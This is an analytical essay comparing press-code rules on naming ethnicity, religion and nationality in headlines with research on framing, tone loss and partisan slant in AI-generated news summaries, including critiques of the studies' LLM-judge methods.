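The AP, German and British rules are all based on the idea that a true detail can still be wrong to publish. A rough test of relevance is to imagine the story with a different group in it. The case in the Argus report would have been the same if the man had had two legs, whereas there would have been no story about the first black president if Barack Obama had been white.

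This test gives a less clear answer for the first German criterion, the seriousness of the crime. A murder isn't necessarily more connected with the suspect's origin than a shoplifting is. The Presserat seems to accept that the public has a stronger claim to know about the suspect when the crime is grave, which is a different reason from relevance. Under the British clause, seriousness alone should not be enough to justify mentioning someone's race or religion. But British papers may have more freedom to mention nationality, since the clause doesn't list it. (How much more is unclear, because in the Zambian case IPSO considered whether the word was an irrelevant reference to race.)

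The British rule is also narrower because it protects only individuals. When the columnist Katie Hopkins compared migrants to cockroaches in the Sun, IPSO did not consider the comparison under clause 12 because the column did not identify anyone. It considered the column's accuracy instead and found no breach. Campaigners for Muslims, Jews, Travellers and others have asked for the clause to cover groups, but leading editors refused, Press Gazette reported. In Travellers' Times' *No change to press anti-discrimination rule* (2024), Romani and Traveller charities call the rule "rarely triggered".

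IPSO explained the limit when it dealt with a complaint from Fatima Manji, a Channel 4 journalist, about a Sun column in which the writer asked whether she should have presented coverage of the Nice terror attack in a hijab. IPSO concluded that banning pejorative references to a religion, as well as to a person, would restrict debate about religious ideas and practices. That worry is fair for opinion columns but applies less to news headlines, which aren't supposed to contain arguments.

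Because of this limit, clause 12 would not cover most of the Springfield headlines, which refer to "Haitian immigrants" as a group and identify no individual Haitian. Guideline 12.1 doesn't fit well either, because it deals with suspects and offenders, and the Springfield story was about a politician repeating a rumour. An editor would have to rely on broader rules. In Britain, clause 1 forbids misleading information, including headlines that the article doesn't support. Clause 2 of the German code is more relevant because it forbids editing or headlines that distort the meaning of information and requires newsrooms to label rumours as such.

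The German code also comes close to banning some framing drift, but only in one kind of text. Under guideline 2.3, people who pass on a condensed advance report of a forthcoming publication must not shorten it or add to it in a way that gives essential parts a different slant, or that allows false conclusions harmful to third parties. An accurate summary could break that rule, but I doubt it would fail many automated accuracy checks, which look for individual claims that the source doesn't support.

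Publishers who have signed the German press code are responsible for AI-generated content as well as for what their staff write. British editors are responsible for all editorial material in their print and online editions, though their code doesn't mention AI. But both codes are self-regulation by the press. If a browser or chatbot rewrites a newspaper's headline, the newspaper's editor didn't choose the new words, and the company that makes the tool usually hasn't signed a press code.

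### A rumour about one group

The case for naming Haitians in the Springfield headlines is that the rumour was about them. Without the name, readers can't tell who might face harassment, or connect the story with what they have already heard. Vaguer wording such as "False claim about immigrants" isn't obviously kinder, because it extends the accusation to every immigrant in town.

The argument against naming the group is that people who read only the headline will see "Haitian" next to "eating pets", perhaps in several headlines on the same day, and may remember the pairing but forget that the claim was false. The German practice rules also weigh against naming it, since they require facts to support a claimed link between a group and a crime.

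Whether naming a group informs or misleads readers depends largely on the rest of the headline. "Haitians accused of eating pets in Ohio" names the group and leaves the accusation unchallenged. "Police find no evidence for rumour about Haitians and pets" also names the group, but gives readers the most important fact about the rumour. It also makes the police, not the Haitians, the ones doing something. I would accept the second headline and reject the first, even though counting identity terms would not distinguish them.

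A model that shortens the second headline can easily turn it into the first. Under a six-word limit, it may keep "Haitians" and "pets", which make the story recognisable, and cut the correction. An editor, or a tool with a sensible rule, would drop the group's name first.

### A suspect's nationality

In July 2019, Germans publicly debated the case of a man suspected of a crime at Frankfurt's main station. The German press council, the Presserat, responded with *Klare Kriterien zur Nationalitäten-Nennung von Straftätern* (2019), which reminded newsrooms that each had to decide for itself whether to give his nationality. They could justify giving it if the crime was especially serious, but not just to satisfy curiosity.

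For an ordinary offence, the presumption against naming a group seems right. If an article mentions in its sixth paragraph that a man arrested for stealing a bicycle is Romanian, the headline "Romanian man arrested over bicycle theft" would be accurate, but it would suggest that his nationality is connected to the theft. If a judge later keeps him in custody because he could leave for Romania, his nationality explains the decision, and a headline about the custody hearing could reasonably mention it. The German rules call for this kind of case-by-case judgement.

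A newspaper that gives suspects' origins only when they are foreign can mislead its readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose it publishes 100 crime reports, 80 with German suspects and 20 with foreign ones. Every origin that readers see is then foreign, although four in five suspects are German. Readers would see the true proportions if the paper gave every suspect's origin, and might guess at them if it gave none.

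The same arithmetic applies to AI summaries. Suppose Apple's model summarised stories about 80 White and 20 Hispanic protagonists, and mentioned their ethnicity at the rates AI Forensics found (53% and over 80%). It would label about 42 people as White and at least 16 as Hispanic, so Hispanic people would account for at least 27% of the labels but only 20% of the protagonists. Someone checking the summaries one at a time would miss this pattern, because no single summary would contain a mistake.

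Leaving out an offender's origin can reduce readers' trust. According to junge Welt, a left-wing German daily, one in four subscribers in a regional newspaper's reader survey thought the paper was hiding the origin of foreign offenders out of consideration for them. This suspicion was part of the pressure on the German rule before the Presserat rewrote it in March 2017. In *Plenum beschließt neue Richtlinie 12.1*, the Presserat explained that many newsrooms wanted an up-to-date rule they could use in practice.

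The junge Welt commentary calls the new rule a victory for the far right and argues that it has neither reduced prejudice nor increased trust. It adds that comment sections under reports about *German* suspects regularly fill with racist speculation. If so, some readers won't believe a paper whatever it prints, and openness about origin can have only a limited effect. But the comments don't show that the rule had no effect, because they come from the minority of readers who choose to comment.

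Giving every suspect's origin, including when it is German, would answer the charge of concealment and remove the signal that selective naming sends. But it would also put a nationality into many reports where it explains nothing, and it seems to conflict with guideline 12.1, under which newsrooms should normally leave out minority origins. I think the policy suits the crime pages as a whole better than headlines, because readers notice the first word of a headline much more than a detail that appears in the same place in every report.

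### Victims of a hate crime

Suppose a man shouts abuse about Sikhs at a bus stop and then attacks two Sikh men. The victims' religion appears to be the motive, so it is "genuinely relevant" in the British sense. In Germany, guideline 12.1 allows editors to mention it because the guideline covers only suspects and offenders. Guideline 8.2 protects victims' identities, but it mainly covers names and photographs, and "two Sikh men" doesn't identify anyone in a large city.

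The attacker's own ethnicity may well be irrelevant in the same story. A headline tool instructed never to mention ethnicity or religion would leave out both the attacker's and the victims'. This would prevent some bad headlines about suspects, but it would also produce "Two men hurt in bus stop attack", which omits why they were hurt.

The omission matters more as the violence gets worse. If gunmen stop a bus, check the passengers' identity cards and kill the 14 who belong to one ethnic group, a summary might read "Gunmen kill 14 residents in bus attack". Every word would be true, but the summary omits the cause, in Entman's sense, and readers could mistake the attack for a robbery. People elsewhere who belong to the same group would not learn that they might be in danger.

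The relevance tests give an editor little help here because they cover when a newsroom *may* name a group, not when it *must*. Writing "residents" doesn't breach clause 12, so a complaint would have to argue under the accuracy rules that the summary misled readers by omission. SPJ's 2014 warning against oversimplifying in summaries fits the case better, but its code is voluntary and unenforceable.

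Even in a case like this, early reports of a motive can be wrong. Naming the victims' group also often implies which group the killers came from, which could lead to reprisals against people who had nothing to do with the attack. An editor might reasonably wait a few hours for confirmation before putting the ethnicity in a headline. But once the article reports, on good evidence, that the gunmen chose their victims by ethnicity, I can't see a good reason for a summary to leave it out.

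The choice is hardest when the motive is unknown. For example, police might find two injured Sikh men at a bus stop and not say why they were attacked. Neither obvious headline is neutral, because "Two Sikh men attacked at bus stop" will lead many readers to assume a hate crime, while "Two men attacked at bus stop" will lead most of them not to think of one. If the police are investigating that possibility, the best option may be to report the uncertainty, as in "Police investigate whether attack on two Sikh men was hate crime". At eleven words, that headline would just fit a twelve-word limit but might not fit on a phone.

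## Do AI summaries interpret events more than human summaries do?

Some AI summaries probably do. Pastorino and Moosavi compared 27 summarization systems with human-written summaries of BBC stories and found that the more capable systems usually added an interpretation more often, especially to political news. But most of those systems are now old. Another group of researchers studied tone and found that models removed it from news interviews slightly more often than they added it.

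### Framed or not framed

Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark, Frame In, Frame Out, has 15,499 summaries of BBC articles. The summarization systems include small ones such as BART and T5, as well as GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Each system had to reduce an article to one sentence, which required a choice about what to emphasize.

A summary counts as "framed" if it presents the story through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by using evaluative words, assigning responsibility or selectively omitting details. In the meat example, only the model's summary is framed, because it uses the phrase "growing scandal".

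The two sentences also differ in quality. The model wrote of "meat products that contain animals", which is true of all meat, and left out both the species and the study. The human sentence also uses emphasis, since it puts the donkey first. The label depends on where annotators think emphasis becomes interpretation, and sensible annotators could disagree.

Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled every summary, and the majority decided. An expert in framing analysis then labelled 320 randomly chosen model summaries, and settled the uncertain ones with a second expert. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.616 between jury and expert. The formula is:

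κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published figures imply that the jury and the expert agreed on about 81% of the summaries, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.62. This is respectable for such a subjective label, but the jury still disagreed with the expert on about one summary in five.

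### Correcting the jury's mistakes

Of the summaries that the jury called framed, the expert agreed on 77.8%. Of those it called not framed, the expert considered 16.3% framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each "framed" vote as 0.778 and each "not framed" vote as 0.163, and take the average. If the jury calls a share *p* of a system's summaries framed, then

calibrated rate = 0.778 × *p* + 0.163 × (1 − *p*)

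For a jury rate of 60%, this gives 0.467 + 0.065 = 0.532, or about 53%. Calibrated rates always fall between 16.3% and 77.8%, even for a system that never interprets events or always does. The formula also shrinks a ten-point difference between two systems to about six points. It can't change how systems rank, so it is odd that the paper mentions small ranking shifts between the weighted and unweighted results.

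These weights may not suit the human summaries. The expert labelled only model summaries, and the jury may make different mistakes on a journalist's sentence. Even if its error rates were the same, a larger share of its "framed" votes would be false alarms when framing is rarer, just as a positive medical test is less reliable for a rare disease. A fixed weight of 0.778 does not account for this.

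The jury's errors could change the estimates substantially. The published figures imply that the jury caught about 81% of the framed summaries and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others. For human summaries of health and science stories, the calibrated rate is 31%, which corresponds to the jury flagging about 24%. But a jury with those error rates would flag about 19% of summaries even if none were framed, so the true rate might be only about 8%. By the same reasoning, the rate for human summaries of political news would be about 66% instead of 53%.

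Either correction could be wrong. Both still score models higher than humans wherever the jury did, so the comparison depends mainly on whether the jury judges AI and human summaries in the same way. Having experts label a few hundred of the human summaries would help to check this.

### Topics, training and size

Journalists framed their summaries most often in political news, at about 53%, and least often in health and science, at 31%. Nearly all the high-capacity models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many did in health and science. Since journalists already interpreted events in about half of their political summaries, the result for politics is less dramatic than it may sound.

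Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, reduced framing. Systems fine-tuned on summaries from the same BBC dataset had lower framing rates than their base versions, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 7.8% to 19.3%. This makes sense, since they were trained to imitate the kind of sentence used as the human baseline.

Small systems such as BART framed events less than large ones such as GPT-4, but within a family of models the larger versions tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44). Both results can be true because GPT-4 differs from BART in much more than size. Pastorino and Moosavi suggest that training matters more than the number of parameters. They also warn that some small systems wrote such poor summaries that a frame would be hard to express or detect, so a low rate of framing isn't always a sign of neutrality.

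Length may explain a little of the difference, because longer texts have more room for interpretation, but the correlation between length and framing is only 0.19. The paper gives average lengths of 147 words for framed texts and 83 for unframed ones. Those figures are far too high for single sentences and may be character counts, since the human-written summary about meat has 19 words and 105 characters.

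Most of the systems are old. BART and GPT-2 date from 2019, GPT-3 from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023. The May 2026 revision of the paper did not add current models, so its rates are weak evidence about the summaries readers get from browsers and search engines today.

### Changes of tone in interviews and reviews

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared AI summaries with their full source texts instead of with human summaries. It also used "framing" in a narrower sense. A language model labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any mismatch counted as a change of framing. The sources were 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Averaged over the six models that wrote the summaries, 26.42% of summaries had a different label from their source.

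The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks the changes down for four models:

| Source and model | Negative to neutral | Positive to neutral | Neutral to negative | Neutral to positive | Negative to positive | Positive to negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.2% | 1.9% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
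| Interviews, Llama-3-8B | 8.9% | 2.3% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Interviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Interviews, Phi-3-mini | 13.1% | 2.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.9% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Reviews, Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Reviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.7% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
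| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 6.9% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

Adding up the columns shows that 11.2% to 15.5% of the interview summaries lost a positive or negative tone, and 9.7% to 11.5% gained one. Complete reversals were very rare. The review summaries lost a tone much more often than they gained one. The most common change these four models made to a review was from positive to neutral, although ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the models as leaning positive.

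A summary can be fair even when its label differs from the original's. In one example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet, complains about its storage and ends by returning it. The judge labelled this review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the customization and the apps, lists the drawbacks and reports the return, which seems a fair account of a customer who was "disappointed".

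Some of the measured changes are probably mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 Amazon reviews. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, even a faithful summary would get a different label about 15% of the time, roughly the rate of change measured in reviews for GPT-3.5 and both Llama models. The real error is probably smaller, because a summary that keeps a review's ambiguity should produce the same mistake. The judge's accuracy on interviews is unknown.

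The two models added later changed the tone of interviews more often than the original four. Qwen3-4B did so in 45.9% of cases and Gemma-3-27B in 41.9%, compared with 21.9% to 26.2% for the original models. So newer models are not necessarily more faithful in tone.

Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries favoured the start of a text. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was noticeably more similar to the first third than to the middle third. Such a summary could distort an interview in which the guest makes a bold claim early on and qualifies it later. The researchers defended the measure by arguing that all parts of an interview are equally valid, but the editor who oversaw the peer review replied that in that case there would be no point in summarizing.

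A peer reviewer of the study by Alessa and colleagues pointed out that it had no human summaries for comparison, and that a slight change of tone might be reasonable editorial judgement. Alessa and colleagues conceded that they could not tell whether models were better or worse than people. They argued that people could not feasibly write summaries at the scale models do, so what matters is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is a good reason to study models alone, but the comparison with humans has to come from Pastorino and Moosavi.

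*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) and *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) also describe a loss of tone. In an example from the first paper, a model replaces "deeply concerning" with a neutral statement of fact. That summary would probably count as less framed under Pastorino and Moosavi's measure, but it could count as a change of framing under Alessa and colleagues' measure. If the journalist had good reason for concern, the neutral version is less faithful. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) proposes a method for keeping wording like "deeply concerning".

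### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a changed tone affects decisions. They recruited 70 people and showed them either original product reviews, which were neutral or negative, or summaries that a model had wrongly turned positive. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. (Live Science also mentions a 60% hallucination rate in answers about the reviews, but that figure comes from a separate task in which models checked news items.)

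The difference is 31 percentage points, or 60% in relative terms, and is statistically strong (chi-squared = 78). A value that high is impossible with 70 independent answers and implies about 700, or ten per person. A simple chi-squared test treats these answers as if they came from 700 different people, which overstates the certainty, but an effect this large would probably survive a stricter test.

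UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers deliberately chose extreme examples. In the table above, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative text positive. Even if each of those had the full effect, the average effect across all summaries would be little more than one percentage point, and some of the other summaries would discourage buyers.

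The altered summaries also differed from the original reviews in more than tone. They were shorter and tidier, and may have left out complaints that would have put a buyer off. The experiment had no third group reading faithful summaries, so researchers can't separate the effect of tone from the effects of these other differences. The experiment does show that readers don't automatically correct for a misleading summary when they have nothing else to go on. That finding may not apply to voters who already have a settled opinion of a politician.

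### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have used current models to repeat Pastorino and Moosavi's comparison. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) comes closest, testing rewriting by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6.

Liu had another model alter 60 news articles so that they favoured or disfavoured someone without changing the facts. Its three methods, applied to the Mill Street vote, would be to use loaded words ("Council axes shelter"), to change who is prominent in the sentence ("Shelter residents lose beds in council vote") and to move a fact such as the neighbours' complaints to the top. The three tested models then had to identify the framing and rewrite the article with as little of it as possible.

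The rewrites mostly kept the facts, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but undid only 4.4% to 6.8% of the alterations. Even when a model correctly identified the kind and direction of the framing, it undid only 7.1% of the alterations. Changes to the order of facts were the hardest to undo. Models that summarise a slanted article may therefore keep much of its framing, though summarising is a different task, and Liu did not test human editors.

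Liu's results also matter for any study that uses several models as judges. DeepSeek flagged 16.7% of the unaltered articles as framed, Qwen 25.0% and Kimi 75.4%. Some of those articles may really have had a frame, but that can't explain why the rates differ so much on nearly the same set. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a benchmark shows that most news is framed or that little of it is.

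A model's ratings can also be affected by the wording it is supposed to assess. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Chinese news, found that changing a headline's framing shifted ratings of how misleading the headline was and how severe the matter was in all four model families tested. Giving the models the article as well substantially reduced the effect on severity ratings.

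*GPF-LiveNews* (2026) offers some evidence that newer models' framing depends less on which group is involved. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had semantic sensitivity scores of 0.031 to 0.039, while several older models scored 0.061 to 0.081. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, at 0.061. These scores don't measure how often a model adds an interpretation, but they are another reason not to assume that results from 2023 still hold.

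### What a yes-or-no label can detect

A "framed" label shows that a summary contains an interpretation, but not which one. "Council closes shelter, abandoning 120 residents" and "Council finally ends neighbours' shelter ordeal" would both count as framed, so a system that wrote only the first kind would get the same score as one that wrote only the second. Researchers need a separate measure to tell whether the change favours the left or the right.

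A model can also change how stories are framed even if it frames as many of them as journalists do. Suppose a journalist and a model each frame 53 of 100 political stories. The model may have kept the journalist's frame in all 53, replaced it in all 53, or framed mostly different stories. Comparing the summaries article by article would show which, and Pastorino and Moosavi's data could support at least part of that comparison.

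The label also doesn't measure harm. A jury might well call "Trump repeats baseless claim about Haitian immigrants" framed because "baseless" is evaluative, but that word protects readers from the rumour. "Gunmen kill 14 residents in bus attack" would probably count as not framed, even though it omits that the gunmen selected their victims by ethnicity, because a judge would have to know this from the article.

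## Do AI summaries make political news more partisan or less?

AI summaries usually make political news somewhat less partisan, according to the best current evidence. In an audit of three web browsers, the summaries often toned down slanted articles and rarely added a slant to neutral ones. The effect varied widely by browser and was close to zero in one. Some other studies report that summaries lean left or right, but they compare the summaries with something other than the original article.

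### Slant in three browsers

For the audit, Xia and colleagues took political articles from January 2024 to June 2025 from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026 they opened each article in Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity's Comet and used the built-in summary function, as a reader would. All three browsers returned a usable summary for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%.

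The audit used a language model, GPT-5.2, as a judge to rate every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. It rated 8,381 articles neutral, 2,919 left-leaning, 2,477 right-leaning and only 214 far left or far right. The audit has no articles from Breitbart or ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, so it provides little evidence about how summaries treat strongly partisan news.

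Averaged over the browsers, 30.8% of slanted articles got a less slanted summary. In the other direction, 5.3% of neutral articles got a slanted one. (The paper also gives 2.6% for this, which seems to be the average of the leftward and rightward rates instead of their sum.)

| | Left-leaning articles softened | Right-leaning articles softened | Texts labelled neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original articles | – | – | 8,381 (60.8%) |
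| Edge summaries | 34% | 53% | 10,303 (74.8%) |
| Chrome summaries | 30% | 28% | 9,350 (67.9%) |
| Comet summaries | 21% | 19% | 8,642 (62.7%) |

Edge had by far the largest effect, and only its effect differed significantly between left and right. Comet's summaries had nearly the same mix of slant as the articles. For example, 2,477 articles and 2,469 summaries leaned right.

Some of the softening may come from attribution. The judge's instructions were to ignore views that a text "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". Suppose a columnist writes that the council has abandoned the residents of Mill Street. A summary that begins "The article argues that the council has abandoned the residents" conveys the whole argument, but the judge should rate it neutral because it only describes someone else's view. Xia and colleagues selected articles by whether the headline was political, which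 would not exclude opinion pieces. For those pieces, a lower slant score can just mean that the summary makes clear whose opinion it is, which is useful to readers.

### Could mislabelling produce the same result?

The judge sometimes mislabels slant, and these errors alone can look like softening. Two annotators read 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries, and the judge's slant label matched one annotator's for 80% of these texts. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale, but the finding depends on distinguishing two neighbouring points, centre and moderate left.

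To see how much damage this could do, imagine 1,000 articles, of which 400 are slanted. Every summary keeps its article's slant exactly. A judge labels each text as slanted or neutral, is right 80% of the time, and makes its mistakes on articles and summaries independently. An article will seem softened if the judge calls it slanted and its summary neutral:

- Among the 400 slanted articles, the judge gets the article right and the summary wrong in 400 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 64 cases.
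- Among the 600 neutral articles, it gets the article wrong and the summary right in 600 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 96 cases.

So 160 articles seem softened although nothing has changed. By the same calculation, another 160 seem newly slanted. The judge calls 440 articles slanted (320 correctly and 120 wrongly), so the apparent softening rate is 160/440, or 36%. That is higher than the audit's 30.8%, so a softening rate by itself is very weak evidence that summaries soften the news.

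Comparing the number of changes in each direction is more informative. If nothing really changes and the judge treats articles and summaries alike, the two numbers should be about equal, however many mistakes the judge makes. In the audit, they were about 1,650 and 440 per browser. Labels changed for only about 15% of articles, compared with 32% in the example, so the judge probably either made fewer mistakes or made many of the same mistakes on an article and its summary.

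Mislabelling therefore can't explain the overall result, though it could explain most of the result for Comet. The label counts imply that around 1,000 of Comet's summaries turned a slanted article neutral and around 700 turned a neutral article slanted. The net gain was only 261 neutral texts, equal to 5% of the slanted articles. The net gain was 18% for Chrome and 36% for Edge. These net figures show the size of the effect better than the softening rates do.

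They still assume that the judge reads short and long texts in the same way. A summary has fewer sentences that can show a slant, so the judge may be more likely to call it neutral even when it is as slanted as the article. Xia and colleagues report one accuracy figure for articles and summaries together, which can't rule this out. They also had no human-written summaries for comparison, and a journalist cutting the same articles to the same length might have removed just as much slant.

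### Praise and criticism of the two parties

The judge also labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative toward Democrats and toward Republicans. On average, 41.2% of pro-Republican articles got a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. For Democrats, the rates were almost equal, at 34.9% for pro-Democratic articles and 33.3% for anti-Democratic ones. The browsers therefore appear to remove praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them.

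Xia and colleagues think the articles explain at least part of this. They read 20 articles with their 60 summaries and found that praise often consisted of positive framing or one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily lose. Criticism was more often the substance of the story. Articles critical of Republicans also tended to focus on the criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article favourable to Republicans. The labels fit this explanation, since 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic. But the researchers read only five articles of each kind.

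Mislabelling probably explains another part. The judge labelled 4,203 articles anti-Republican but only 835 pro-Republican. If it wrongly put 150 neutral articles in each group, they would be 18% of the pro-Republican group and under 4% of the anti-Republican one. Whenever the judge then correctly labelled the summary of one of these articles neutral, the article would count as softened. This alone will make articles with rarer labels seem to soften more often.

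Counting how many texts of each kind there were before and after avoids this problem. The last three columns below are calculated from the label counts in the audit:

| Stance of text | Articles | Softened, average | Change in number, Edge | Change in number, Chrome | Change in number, Comet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% | −44% | −22% | −14% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% | −20% | −19% | −15% |
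| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% | −16% | −17% | −5% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% | −33% | −25% | −22% |

Measured this way, praise and criticism of Republicans fell by similar amounts in Chrome and Comet, and only Edge shows a large gap. But a different gap appears. In all three browsers, criticism of Democrats fell more than criticism of Republicans and more than praise of Democrats. (These counts have a weakness of their own. If the judge wrongly labels the same number of articles and summaries as pro-Republican, the total will look more stable than it really is, and this matters most for the two rare stances.)

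Edge's wording is another reason to suspect the product and not just the articles. In one case, Comet wrote that an article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses whether Trump is responsible". Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary". In 3.5% of cases it used the word "neutral" instead, including 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased toward softening pro-Republican content more strongly than pro-Democratic content.

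### Where summaries added a slant

When summaries gave neutral articles a slant, it was usually the outlet's own. About 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets got a right-leaning summary and 1% got a left-leaning one. For left-leaning outlets, 6% got a left-leaning summary and almost none got a right-leaning one. Summaries were especially likely to soften the slant of articles that went against their outlet's politics. They did so for 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those in centrist outlets.

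This might be partisan amplification, if a model uses the outlet's name as a cue for how to write. It might equally come from the judge. A Guardian article that the judge rated neutral may have leaned slightly left, and the judge may have detected the lean only in the summary. Giving a browser the same article under two different outlet names would distinguish between these explanations.

The direction also varied by topic. The browsers moved 10% of neutral immigration articles to the left and 2% to the right, and they softened 36% of right-leaning immigration articles but only 16% of left-leaning ones. The softening pattern reversed for Israel and the Middle East, where they softened 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. An average near zero could therefore hide a consistent shift on the one subject a reader follows. Research is still under way on whether summaries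 of news about Israel and Palestine also change how people perceive antisemitism and Islamophobia.

### Centre-collapse

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) use the term "centre-collapse" for a model's tendency toward the centre regardless of the source or the instructions. They tested nine models, first on identifying slant and then on writing.

In the first test, the models labelled 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. According to AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias, a third of the articles belonged in each class, so random guessing would score 33%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 48%, followed by GPT-5 at 47.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 37%. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often.

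In the second test, the models summarised 1,000 other articles in about 100 tokens each. They did this four times, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the results. The columns show how often its label matched the instruction or, for faithful summaries, the article's AllSides label:

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
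| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% | 12% | 89% | 7% |

When a summary didn't have the intended political slant, it was nearly always centrist rather than slanted the opposite way. Every model in the table was also worse at writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones. The gap was large for DeepSeek, very large for the small Qwen model, and small for Grok.

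The faithful column matters most for ordinary news summaries, and it is much weaker evidence than it looks. A match rate of 43% suggests that the summaries lost most of their articles' slant. But Gemini often disagreed with AllSides about the articles themselves. Its kappa of 0.205 in the first test, with chance agreement at one third, corresponds to an accuracy of 0.333 + 0.205 × 0.667 = 0.47. Even summaries that preserved the slant perfectly might score only about 47% with this judge. The summaries from the five commercial models scored 41% to 44%, so the loss that can be put down to summarising is perhaps three to six percentage points. (This is approximate, because the two tests used different articles.)

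Gemini was one of the models that chose "centre" too often, which could make other models' summaries look more centrist than they were. This tendency can't explain the whole pattern, because Gemini recognised 95% of Grok's left-leaning summaries. Kennedy and colleagues show convincingly that several models resist instructions to write with a slant, but few people who press a browser's summary button give such an instruction.

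Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *NewsLensAI*, report a similar "centrist drift" in 1,500 articles. A classifier labelled each article and its summary as left, centre or right, and the two labels differed for 41.3% of Llama 3's summaries. This fell to 26.7% when the prompt listed the article's important people, organisations, places and dates. With the same kind of list, the figure for Gemini 1.5 was 24.5%.

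The abstract states that the drift was toward the centre, but these percentages include changes in every direction, and the published results don't break them down. The prompt also asked for an "unbiased" summary, so some movement to the centre would be the model following instructions. Mislabelling could also account for a large part of the total, since an 80% accurate judge would have found changes in 32% of cases in the example above. The drop from 41.3% to 26.7% is harder to dismiss, because the model, the articles and the classifier stayed the same.

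### Two studies that found a lean

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, found that summaries leaned toward the Democrats. They gave 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights to four models, and asked for a pro-Democratic, a pro-Republican and a neutral summary of each. Then they tested how easily a classifier could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan kind. Their polarization index is

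P = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

where diff stands for how well the classifier separates the two sets. If it could tell Democratic from neutral summaries 70% of the time and Republican from neutral ones 75% of the time, P would be −5%. A negative value means that the neutral summaries read more like the Democratic ones.

P was negative for every topic, with averages from −2.05% for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63% for guns. The most negative single value, −9.49%, was also for guns. In an example about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico, the supposedly neutral summary includes the claim that there is an "urgent need for gun control", which an editor would reject in a news summary. The pro-Democratic summary has almost the same wording.

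However, the index is flawed because it compares a model's neutral summaries only with the same model's partisan ones, not with the article. If a model's imitation of a Republican is a caricature, full of phrases that nobody else uses, the classifier will identify it easily and P will be negative, even if the neutral summaries match their articles perfectly. The models, LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2, also date from 2023 and are far weaker than those now in browsers.

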